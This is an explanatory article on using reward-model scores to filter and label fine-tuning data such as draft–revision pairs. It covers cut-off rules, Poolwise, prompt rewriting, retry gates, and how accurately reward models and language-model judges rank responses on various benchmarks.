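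A second reward model gave broadly similar margins on the two datasets where the researchers compared them, but it produced more strongly negative ones. The main reward model was not fully independent of the labels because its training data included UltraFeedback.

When the reward model disagrees with a label, either could be wrong. If the labels and the reward model were each right 85 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, they would agree on about 75 percent of pairs. Keeping only those pairs would cut the share of wrong labels from 15 to 3 percent. But half of the discarded pairs would have had correct labels, so reversing the labels instead of discarding the pairs would introduce as many errors as it fixed.

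The researchers then built a new dataset from all five. They removed pairs with poorly written or very easy prompts, pairs where the reward model disagreed with the label, and pairs whose chosen response scored low for its dataset. This left 170,000 pairs, 37 percent fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the five. A Llama model trained on the new dataset averaged 54.2 across 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0 for one trained on TuluDPO, but it scored slightly lower on following instructions and writing code.

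The researchers linked those losses to a change in the mix of tasks. The paper's two breakdowns don't match, but both show smaller shares of information-seeking and reasoning prompts than in TuluDPO. In one, information-seeking prompts fell from 49 to 29 percent and reasoning prompts from 19 to 6 percent. In the other, they fell from 38 to 31 percent and from 9 to 6 percent. Combining the datasets, rather than the filters, may have caused part of the change.

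To repair the mix, the researchers first added 17,000 pairs, mainly maths and code. They then added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, accepting prompts of only average quality for the last group. The final dataset, UltraMix, was still 30 percent smaller than TuluDPO. It raised the Llama model's average to 56.0 and a Qwen model's from 59.6 to 62.1, and produced the best average for all eight models in the study.

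Djuhera and colleagues also tested the filters separately. Neither removing only the pairs that the reward model disagreed with nor filtering only by prompt quality beat the unfiltered TuluDPO. Leaving out the reward filter while keeping the other steps did worse than TuluDPO. In this project, the reward scores were useful when combined with checks on the prompts and the mix of tasks, but not as the only filter.

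## Cut-off scores applied across many prompts

A developer building a fine-tuning dataset may score revisions from thousands of prompts and keep every one above a single cut-off score. This compares responses to different prompts, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't teach a reward model to do.

### Correct rankings, wrong selection

Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus a constant for its prompt, which training on comparisons does not determine. The table shows an invented split of the earlier scores for the cover letter and the tax answer into these two parts.

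| Response | True quality | Prompt's constant | Score | Cut-off of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letter, draft | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | pass |
| Cover letter, revision | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | pass |
| Tax answer, draft | 0.5 | −2.5 | −2.0 | fail |
| Tax answer, revision | 2.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | fail |

The filter keeps the weak cover letter and drops the much better tax answer. It would even keep the unrevised cover letter. Yet the reward model ranked both pairs correctly and got both margins exactly right, so its accuracy would be 100 percent on a benchmark that only compares responses to the same prompt.

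Differences in score levels between prompts may also be useful. Because one network scores all the prompts, it could learn that language models write better packing lists than tax advice. Higher scores for packing lists would then help a developer who wants the best responses overall. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

### Poolwise

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to measure this. The protocol takes a pool of responses to many prompts, a reward model's score for each response and a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings. It keeps the highest-scoring responses, up to a fixed share of the pool, and reports their average quality. It reports accuracy within prompts separately.

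The main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each prompt had four responses, each rated by one annotator. Keeping 30 percent of the 1,512 responses left 454. The six core reward models each had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and three were trained on preference pairs and three on ratings.

A random selection would have had an average rating of 2.83. The reward models' selections averaged 3.20 to 3.33, and choosing by the human ratings themselves would have given 3.73. The models therefore achieved roughly 40 to 55 percent of the possible improvement. The 3.73 figure is somewhat too high, because a selection based on single ratings also benefits from annotators who happened to be generous.

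To find the source of the models' shortfall, the researchers then kept each model's ranking within every prompt but used the human ratings to decide how many responses to take from each prompt. This would have raised the average by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would have added at most another 0.055. About nine-tenths of the shortfall therefore came from how many responses the models took from each prompt, which ordinary accuracy tests don't measure.

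### Why subtracting the prompt's average fails

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried to correct for a possible constant offset in each prompt's scores. They had two small language models write twelve extra responses to each prompt, scored these responses, and subtracted their average score from the score of every candidate for that prompt. This cannot change the ranking within a prompt, but it made the selection worse for all six reward models.

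| Reward model | Average rating, raw scores | Change after subtraction | Share of selection replaced | Rating of responses added | Rating of responses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| Tulu 3 | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| ArmoRM | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| URM | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 |
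| DPA | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 |

The change in each row is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the last two columns. For the first model, that is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33.

Subtracting each prompt's average score fails because the average reflects real differences in quality as well as the arbitrary constant. About 26 percent of the variation in HelpSteer's human ratings lay between prompts, so some prompts tended to get better responses than others. Suppose there is no arbitrary constant, and the reference responses average 3.0 for a recipe question and 1.0 for a legal question. After subtraction, a recipe that scored 3.2 falls to 0.2 and a legal answer that scored 1.8 falls to 0.8, so the legal answer ranks higher even though it is worse.

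The selections shifted in the same direction. After subtraction, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated candidates, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated.

Milder corrections did no better. The researchers tried subtracting only a fraction of the average, choosing the fraction on half the prompts and testing it on the other half. The best fraction was zero in all but one case, where it was a tenth. Fitting formulas to predict ratings from both the raw score and the reference average also brought no clear gain over the raw scores.

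The loss appeared at every retention level from 10 to 70 percent. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses obey instructions such as a word limit, subtraction also lowered the pass rate of selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries the loss was smaller, and one of the six models improved very slightly.

The case for subtraction would be stronger on data where prompts don't differ in quality. In HelpSteer2, a later dataset, differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variation in human ratings, but for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the six models' scores. Most of the variation between prompts in the models' scores therefore can't reflect differences in helpfulness that the annotators saw.

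### Training the level as well as the ranking

A developer can instead use ratings to teach the reward model where each prompt's scores should sit. For the responses to one prompt, let e be the score minus the human rating. The average squared error splits into two parts:

average of e² = average of (e − ē)² + ē²

Here ē is the average error for the prompt. The first part depends only on differences between responses to that prompt. The second is zero when the prompt's average score equals its average rating.

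Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of small Qwen3 models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One version used both parts of the loss, another used both but shuffled the average ratings among prompts, and the third used only the first part. They trained each version five times and tested it on 1,123 new prompts, again keeping 30 percent of responses.

| Training | Average rating selected, 1.7B model | Accuracy within prompts, 1.7B model | Average rating selected, 0.6B model | Accuracy within prompts, 0.6B model |
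|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct averages | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled averages | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| No averages | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.20 | 74.2% |

Training with correct averages gave the best selection at both sizes and in all five runs. The shuffled version shows that the benefit came from the information in the averages, not just from the extra term in the loss. The models trained without averages were the most accurate within prompts, so a developer who chose by the usual benchmark would have picked a worse filter.

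The researchers also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on HelpSteer2 pairs and tested them on the original 378 HelpSteer prompts. The version with correct averages selected responses with an average rating of 3.22, compared with 3.04 for the version trained with Bradley–Terry. Their accuracies within prompts were much closer, at 68.1 and 66.8 percent.

### Reusing a cut-off on new data

A cut-off set on one dataset may keep a different share of responses on another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set each model's cut-off to keep 30 percent of responses on half the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, the same cut-offs kept 26 to 35 percent. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six models.

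Prompt length can also shift the scores. In one comparison on single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, all 17 released models scored responses lower on average when the prompt was in the longer half, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings showed no clear difference between the two halves. A single cut-off on such a model's scores would discard too many responses to long prompts.

Changing the reward model requires a new cut-off. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, notes that score ranges can differ widely between models, so it converts each model's scores to ranks within each prompt before averaging across prompts.

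Poolwise has not shown that better selection produces a better language model. In a preliminary test, the researchers used DPO to train two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, one on data selected with raw scores and the other on data selected with adjusted scores. Each version won only about half of its comparisons with the starting model, so the training had too little measurable effect to show which selection was better. The pools also contained ordinary responses instead of revisions, and the main result is based on 378 prompts.

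### Rewriting the prompt instead of the response

A response can also score low because of its prompt. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) built a pipeline that revises prompts but not responses. One of their examples is "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?", which no model can answer without more context. The pipeline rewrote it as a request for the typical length of needles used in veterinary procedures on monkeys' ears.

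For each prompt, the model in training writes two responses and the reward model ArmoRM scores them. If the lower score is below 0.13, GPT-4o grades the prompt on seven criteria, including clarity and safety, and rewrites it. The model then answers the new prompt, and ArmoRM scores the new responses. The cycle stops when both responses reach 0.13 or after three rewrites. ArmoRM's scores then determine which response is chosen and which is rejected for preference training.

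The researchers say the cut-off of 0.13 marks about the top 30 percent of initial scores. If so, the pipeline would send at least 70 percent of prompts for rewriting, because one response below the cut-off is enough. Elsewhere they say about 30 percent were rewritten, which contradicts this. The average lower score rose only from 0.100 to 0.114, so many prompts never reached the cut-off.

Lee and colleagues compared the method with other ways of improving 32,000 examples from the UltraFeedback dataset. The table gives win rates for Llama 3 8B after DPO, with the AlpacaEval figures adjusted for response length.

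| Training data | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.9% | 39.7% |
| Low-scoring examples discarded | 9.0% | 34.1% |
| Responses refined | 11.8% | 38.1% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 9.8% | 33.8% |
| Prompts refined | 18.8% | 47.8% |

Discarding data made the model worse than leaving the data alone, perhaps partly because it left fewer examples. Refining the responses made little difference.

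The researchers tried cut-offs of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.15. Most gave better results than the original data, and the best results came at about 0.10 to 0.13. DPO still did well at the highest cut-off, but results fell for SimPO, a variant that needs no frozen copy of the starting model. Lee and colleagues suggested that too much rewriting makes the responses less varied.

In another of their experiments, rewriting every prompt once, whatever its score, gave a win rate of 19.5 percent on AlpacaEval and beat the version with the cut-off on five of six measures. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the rewriting, and the cut-off may mainly avoid unnecessary rewrites.

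For 30 prompts, half of them selected for rewriting, the reward model ArmoRM's decision on whether a prompt needed work matched the majority of three human judges 76.7 percent of the time. Guessing would match about half the time. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be between 59 and 88 percent. ArmoRM's choice of the better response matched the human majority 71.4 percent of the time.

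Comparing scores before and after rewriting a prompt has the same weakness as comparing scores across unrelated prompts, because each prompt has its own constant. Some of the rise from 0.100 to 0.114 could come from prompt wording that raises ArmoRM's scores whatever the response. The win rates are better evidence because they don't depend on ArmoRM. When a different reward model was used to choose the preferred responses, refining the prompts still raised the AlpacaEval win rate, but by 2.2 points instead of 6.9.

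The rewrites sometimes changed the task too. Human judges found that 88.4 percent of 60 rewritten prompts kept the core task. In one that didn't, a question about chopping vegetables with a corkscrew became an instruction to hold a knife safely.

### Rising cut-offs

Some methods raise the cut-off as training proceeds. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example. The language model generates a large set of responses, and a reward model scores them. The developers train the language model on the responses that score above a cut-off, then raise the cut-off and train again on the smaller set that remains. They can then generate new responses from the improved model and repeat the process.

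Raising the cut-off magnifies differences between prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a constant of 0.5 and half have −0.5, while true quality in both halves is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Cut-off | Responses kept | Share from prompts with the higher constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69% |
| 1 | 19% | 82% |
| 2 | 4% | 91% |

By the last round, training would use almost nothing from half the prompts, although their responses were just as good.

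*Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified ReST for maths and coding problems by scoring each response as right or wrong, so a correct answer gets the same score on every prompt. Easy problems still supply more of the filtered data, but only because the model solves them more often.

### Retrying until a response passes

A developer can rewrite a failed response and test it again instead of discarding it. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built this into CuratorKIT, a software library that generates and filters training data. Its "reward gate" is a language-model judge that grades a response on several qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, and by default requires an average of 0.7 out of 1. If a response fails, the library prompts the generating model to rewrite it once, giving it the lowest-scoring quality and the judge's comment. The same gate scores the rewrite, and a second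 failure is final. A separate gate checks answers against the source document and allows several repair attempts.

The same group tested these repairs in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026). Across three generating models, repairs raised the number of accepted examples from 14,047 to 19,940, a gain of 42 percent. After one rewrite, 21 percent of the smallest model's reward-gate failures were accepted, compared with 67 percent of the largest model's.

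That success rate could reflect better answers or answers that better suit the judge. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the data and measured how closely its answers overlapped with reference answers. The extra examples from repairs brought no clear benefit on this measure. With data from the largest generator, the overlap was 0.559 with repairs, 0.576 with filtering alone and 0.573 with no filtering. With data from the smallest generator, repairs and filtering alone gave almost equal results, and both beat unfiltered data.

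The study also tested blind retrying, in which the model writes up to five fresh responses until one passes both gates. The researchers had planted faults in about 20 percent of the examples. After blind retrying, the gates still rejected only 40 to 54 percent of the examples with planted faults. Some of the rest may have been properly fixed, since a new response replaced the faulty one.

The paper gives higher rejection rates for targeted repair, 67 to 89 percent, but these probably describe the data before repair, so they can't show that targeted repair lets fewer faults through. For the largest generator, rejecting 89 percent of the planted faults and the reported 29 percent of other examples would leave about 59 percent of the data. That is close to the 58 percent the pipeline accepted before repairs, and well below the 88.5 percent it accepted after them.

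Retrying after a rejection lets more bad responses through the gate. Suppose a model can answer 700 of 1,000 prompts well and always answers the other 300 badly. The gate passes 80 percent of good responses and 10 percent of bad ones, with independent errors on each attempt. For each of the 300 prompts, the chance that a bad response passes within k attempts is 1 − 0.9ᵏ.

| Maximum attempts | Good responses kept | Bad responses kept | Share of kept data that is bad |
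|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 30 | 5% |
| 2 | 672 | 57 | 8% |
| 6 | 700 | 141 | 17% |

The first retry adds 112 good responses and 27 bad ones. The next four retries together add only 28 good ones and 84 bad ones, because by then nearly all the remaining prompts are ones the model can't answer. This supports CuratorKIT's limit of one rewrite at the reward gate.

Lee and colleagues' rule is safer in one respect, because both responses must pass. With the same 10 percent error rate, two bad responses would both pass 1 percent of the time. The chance of this happening at least once over an initial attempt and three rewrites would be about 4 percent.

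A second, independent gate would also help. If it had the same error rates, applying it once to the data from six attempts would leave 560 good responses and 14 bad ones. If the two gates shared a bias, the second would remove far fewer bad responses. Showing the judge's comments to the rewriting model can make shared errors worse, since each attempt moves closer to what that judge scores highly.

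### Choosing a rule

A fixed cut-off is useful for deciding whether a response is good enough to imitate, as in supervised fine-tuning. It works best when scores are tied to ratings or correctness. The amount of data it keeps rises or falls with the quality of the responses.

A percentile cut-off, such as the top 30 percent, suits a fixed training budget and adjusts when a new reward model uses a different range of scores. However, it keeps the same share of responses even when the pool is poor, and it doesn't remove differences between prompts. Taking the top 30 percent within each type of task preserves the mix of tasks but keeps weaker responses on tasks the model does badly.

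A margin within each prompt suits decisions about whether a revision beats its draft, including the choice of pairs for DPO.

Developers who want a model to imitate revisions can require both a margin and a minimum quality. They could have people rate a sample from each type of prompt, then find the score that corresponds to the minimum quality for that type. In the invented example, a minimum quality of 1.5 means a cut-off of 2.5 for cover letters and −1.0 for tax questions, so the tax revision would pass and the cover letter would fail.

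## How often reward models judge revisions correctly

On three demanding benchmarks, a leading small reward model of late 2026 picks the better response 76 to 92 percent of the time, but those benchmarks rarely pair a draft with its own revision. In the most direct test on revisions, a specialised reward model agreed with experienced writers 66 percent of the time, and only 55 percent when the two scores were close.

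### What the benchmarks measure

Reward models have come close to the maximum score on RewardBench, the test behind many of the earlier results. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scores 97.6 percent. Reward models make more errors on three newer benchmarks.

*RewardBench 2* uses newly collected human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original *RewardBench*. Its 1,865 cases cover factuality, relevance, maths, precise instructions, safety and ties. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) explains that each case outside the ties category has one good response and three worse ones. The reward model is correct if it scores the good response highest, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

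RM-Bench contains pairs of responses that differ subtly in content, and their style varies so that length and formatting are unreliable clues. JudgeBench contains pairs of responses to difficult questions, with only one objectively correct response in each pair. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy on both.

The table combines results from *CLM-as-a-Judge*, *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026).

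| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | reward model | 87.6 | 92.3 | 76.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B version | reward model | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| ArmoRM 8B | reward model | 66.5 | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3 30B, trained to give reasons | generative reward model | – | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | language-model judge | 73.2 | 72.6 | 61.5 |
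| GPT-4o | language-model judge | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | language-model judge | – | – | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | language-model judge | – | – | 95.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | language-model judge | – | – | 96.4 |

Large general models now score much higher on JudgeBench than small trained reward models. Norman and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in March and April 2026, but their methods differed from those of other studies. GPT-4o scored 66.7 percent in their test but 59.8 percent in the table, so gaps of a few points between studies mean little.

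Measured accuracy also depends on the benchmark's format. On RewardBench 2, the stronger Skywork model picked the best of four responses 87.6 percent of the time, but ranked the good response above a single worse one 95.0 percent of the time. Labelling a revision is more like the second task, since it only requires comparing the revision with its draft.

### Why a revision can be hard to tell from its draft

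A draft and its revision may differ in only one sentence, while the two responses in a benchmark comparison often differ throughout. When only one sentence has changed, the label depends on whether the reward model's score is sensitive to that change.

Text shared by the original response and its revision shrinks the true difference in quality between them, which makes the comparison harder. But it also gives both responses some of the same scoring errors, which cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, and this makes the comparison easier.

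Suppose the scoring error on each response has a standard deviation of 1. If two unrelated responses differ in true quality by 1 point and have independent errors, the reward model ranks them correctly 76 percent of the time. Light editing might improve true quality by only 0.2 points, and accuracy would then fall to 56 percent if the errors were still independent. If the text shared by the original and the revision gives the errors a correlation of 0.9, accuracy rises to 67 percent, still lower than for the unrelated responses.

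A small edit can also be easy to judge. With the same correlation but a true gain of 1 point, accuracy would be almost 99 percent. Changing L[0] to L[-1] might be such a case for a reward model that can detect errors in Python code. Without that ability, the model would probably give the two answers nearly the same score, because their text is almost identical.

*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a generative reward model to list the differences between two responses and mark each as material or immaterial. The model then turns the material differences into criteria, checks both responses against each criterion and gives a verdict. To produce training examples, the researchers had a larger model write the criteria from the list of differences without seeing the responses, so that it could not tailor the criteria to favour one response.

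The 8-billion-parameter version scored 73.1 percent on the chat section of RM-Bench, compared with 67.8 for ArmoRM and 67.2 for GPT-4o. It did worse than both on the ordinary chat section of RewardBench, scoring 89.4 percent compared with 96.9 and 96.1. Listing differences therefore seems most useful when the differences are subtle. Chen and colleagues did not test the method on drafts and revisions, but it should suit this task, since a simple program can find every change between two versions of a text.

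### A reward model trained on expert edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on drafts and revisions from LAMP, a collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. The paragraphs are 150 to 400 words long and cover fiction and non-fiction. Each has a quality score from 1 to 10 for the versions before and after editing.

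The researchers trained on 1,000 of the paragraphs and kept the rest for validation and testing. Each paragraph supplied two training tasks, picking the edited version from the pair and predicting the score of a single version. The researchers called the trained models Writing Quality Reward Models. The best one was trained on both tasks and built on ModernBERT-Large, a small encoder model. It beat versions built on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

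They then built a benchmark of 4,729 judgements from five datasets. Synthetic Mirror compares human writing with AI writing, and Art or Artifice compares long stories. The LAMP comparisons come from the same collection as the training data. Style Mimic pairs passages by award-winning authors with imitations by writing students, and LM Arena contains crowdworkers' choices between AI responses. The table gives the percentage correct.

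| Model | LAMP | Style Mimic | Art or Artifice | LM Arena | Synthetic Mirror | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Writing Quality Reward Model | 72.6 | 67.3 | 80.6 | 51.0 | 99.8 | 74.3 |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 56.5 | 47.3 | 72.6 | 48.4 | 100.0 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 59.6 | 67.7 | 64.3 |
| Skywork 8B v0.2 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 90.3 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 40.3 | 67.3 | 68.8 | 55.5 | 39.5 | 54.3 |
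| o1 | 39.8 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 56.7 | 25.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 47.7 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 7.5 | 40.9 |

The headline figure of 74 percent is an average with equal weight for each dataset, although LM Arena has 1,959 comparisons and Art or Artifice only 144. Counting every judgement equally gives 70 percent.

Synthetic Mirror also raises the average. The human text is always the better one in that dataset, so a detector that only distinguishes human from AI text can get a perfect score without judging writing quality. Without Synthetic Mirror, the specialised reward model averages 68 percent, o3 63 percent and Skywork 53 percent.

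The LAMP column is the closest match to labelling revisions. The specialised model was right 72.6 percent of the time, and a version trained only to predict scores reached 76.1 percent. Skywork, which scores 93 percent on RewardBench, was close to chance, and GPT-4o and o3 did worse than chance. The general models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Nine writers check the chosen revisions

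Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether the scores could pick out good revisions of new drafts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 50 drafts each from prompts for fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Versions of the same two models, fine-tuned on the expert edits, then wrote 20 revisions of each draft.

The reward model scored all the revisions, and the researchers removed any that scored below the original draft. From the rest, they took the highest-scoring revision and one at random. Nine professional writers ranked these two and the draft, with three writers per set.

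The writers gave the top-scoring revision an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the draft 2.26, where 1 is best. Every random revision had passed the any-improvement rule, yet the writers only slightly preferred these revisions to the drafts, which is a reason to be cautious about the rule.

Across all pairs, the writers' preferences matched the scores 66 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 72.2 percent when the scores differed by more than 1 point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55 percent of the time when the scores differed by 0.5 or less, compared with 80 percent for gaps of more than 3. For comparison, the language-model judge that chose among five summary refinements beat a random choice 56 percent of the time.

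The reward model's preferences matched human choices more often when the gap between its scores was larger, but not at the rates a Bradley–Terry model would give, because this reward model predicts ratings on a 10-point scale. Developers can learn how reliable a given gap is only by comparing it with human choices.

The researchers also applied the experts' edits one at a time to the held-out LAMP drafts, which had about eight edits each. The median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, although the reward model had trained only on unedited and fully edited versions.

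That is good evidence that the score moves in the right direction as edits accumulate, but weaker evidence about any single edit, because a rise of 0.2 falls in the range where writers agreed with the scores only 55 percent of the time. All the edits also came from experts trying to improve the text, so the test does not show whether eight pointless edits would have raised the score as well.

Discarding uncertain cases helped in other tasks too. Wang, He and colleagues built a reward model that generates 32 possible scores for each response, and they used the overlap between two responses' scores to measure how uncertain a comparison is. Dropping the least certain 30 percent of comparisons raised accuracy from 80.8 to 88.1 percent on helpfulness and from 74.0 to 78.5 percent on harmlessness. The gain was only 1 point when the task was to choose the best of several coding solutions. Discarding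 uncertain comparisons does not remove the errors a reward model makes with confidence.

### Wrong solutions that outscore the reference

Mathematics allows a stricter test because a program can check the final answer. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. They then compared each reward model's score for a solution with its score for the dataset's reference solution.

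The reported error rates of about 3 to 12 percent understate the problem because they count wrong solutions that beat the reference as a share of all solutions, including correct ones. If the solver answers most problems correctly, the rate will be low even for a poor reward model. The table shows the rate among wrong solutions only, calculated from the attempts by Llama 3.1 8B.

| Reward model | Reported error rate | Wrong solutions scored above the reference | Correct solutions scored above the reference |
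|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70B | 3.3% | 43 of 216 (20%) | 697 of 1,103 (63%) |
| URM 8B | 3.4% | 45 of 220 (20%) | 364 of 1,099 (33%) |
| Skywork Gemma 27B v0.2 | 5.2% | 68 of 214 (32%) | 545 of 1,105 (49%) |
| Skywork Gemma 27B, original | 12.2% | 161 of 239 (67%) | 1,048 of 1,080 (97%) |

Even the better reward models scored one in five wrong solutions above a correct reference solution, and the original Skywork model did so for two in three. It also scored 97 percent of correct solutions above the reference, so it probably gave higher scores to working written out the way language models write it.

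Nemotron and URM look equally good on wrong solutions, but Nemotron scored correct solutions above the reference almost twice as often. It scored correct solutions above the reference 43 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 13 points for URM. Nemotron may therefore be better for comparing a wrong draft with a corrected revision, since the same model usually writes both and the reference's style doesn't affect the comparison.

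The error rate also depends on which model wrote the solution. URM scored 13 percent of Mistral 7B's wrong solutions above the reference, but 52 percent of Gemma 2 9B's, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are more plausible. The Gemma figure is less certain, because URM's test had 153 wrong Gemma solutions and Nemotron's had 385 on the same problems.

These reward models date from 2024. Newer ones that reason in writing before giving a verdict do far better. The models that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained score about 95 percent on the maths section of RM-Bench. An answer check is still safer where one exists. Dokmeci and colleagues used one to sort solutions into right and wrong before building their preference pairs, and used Nemotron only to pick one solution from each group. Nemotron's errors could therefore make a pair less useful, but could not reverse its label.

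### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model can have high measured accuracy and still judge in a way that will fail on other data. In an example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips. Each must fit within 100 characters and mention playing in advance. Response A exceeds the limit and omits the product's name. Response B meets the limit and names the product but doesn't mention playing in advance. Human experts preferred B.

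OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini also chose B. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the experts' four points, while those from o3-mini matched none. It credited B for its emoji and for a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters", but never compared the length of the advertisements with the limit. It might give the same credit to a revision that added the heading but broke the limit.

Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons for a choice that a model also gives, with partial credit for partial matches. The researchers measured it on 1,000 comparisons in which people had explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into three to seven specific reasons. The model under test gave a verdict and its five main reasons, and another language model matched these with the human reasons, using each reason at most once.

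The two OpenAI models were similarly accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. Even the best models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Reasons that lower this score can still be valid, because a model can identify a real fault that the annotators left out.

Training a reward model on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25 to 21 percent, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. Wang, Liu and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the reasons, so that a correct verdict with poor reasons received little reward. This raised rationale consistency to 37 percent. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it also raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 75.7 to 82.0 percent.

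A language model trained with the reward model that gave better reasons scored 69.1 percent on creative writing prompts, compared with 62.0 percent for one trained with the verdict-only version. Some reward models return only a number, with no reasons to inspect, but developers can still test them by changing one feature of a response at a time and checking how the score changes.

### Consistent judges that are often wrong

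A judge that gives the same answer every time can still be unreliable. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 language-model judges and found two with very stable verdicts and a strong preference for one position. When they repeated the same comparisons, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency. Each response appeared equally often in both positions, but the model chose the one in the same position about 69 percent of the time. Its accuracy on JudgeBench was 64.5 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for consistency and chose one position about 62 percent of the time.

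A trained reward model that scores each response separately is unaffected by the order of the responses, and it normally gives the same text almost the same score each time. This repeatability comes from the model's design and is not evidence that its labels are correct.

Norman and colleagues also recommend correcting accuracy for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

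Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If a judge chooses between two equally common labels and agrees with people 85 percent of the time, kappa is 0.70. On human comparisons from MT-Bench, however, agreement of about 85 percent came with a kappa of about 0.48.

Chance agreement alone can't explain the gap between 85 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.48. With three equally common labels, for A, B and a tie, 85 percent agreement would still give a kappa of 0.78. The 85 percent figure probably leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa includes them. A kappa of 0.48 would then correspond to agreement of about 65 percent across all comparisons. Leaving out ties matters for revision data because many edits change nothing important, so "no better" is often the correct label.

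### Averages that hide weak domains

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) breaks down RM-Bench scores by difficulty. In easy pairs, the better response has the more elaborate style, while in hard pairs the worse response does. The Qwen3 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 82.6 percent, with 91.9 percent on easy pairs and 70.1 on hard ones. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model drops from 88.9 percent on easy pairs to 42.1 on hard ones, which means it preferred the worse, more elaborate response in most hard pairs.

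A reward model's accuracy can vary just as much between subjects. ArmoRM averages 67.7 percent on RM-Bench, but scores 92.4 percent on safety and 53.1 percent on code, so it could be useful for filtering revised refusals and little better than chance at judging revised programs. InternLM2-7B-Reward scores 99.2 percent on RewardBench's chat section and 49.7 percent on RM-Bench's code section.

Judges' rankings also change between benchmarks. Among the 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth by kappa on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. A developer who chose a judge from the MT-Bench ranking could get one of the worst for correcting factual errors.

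### Checking a reward model on one's own revisions

A reward model's accuracy varies with the task, the style and the model that writes the revisions, so developers need to test it on their own data. They can start by randomly sampling pairs of drafts and revisions before any filtering, with only one pair per prompt so that the results are independent. The sample should include enough pairs from each important task and each range of score margins.

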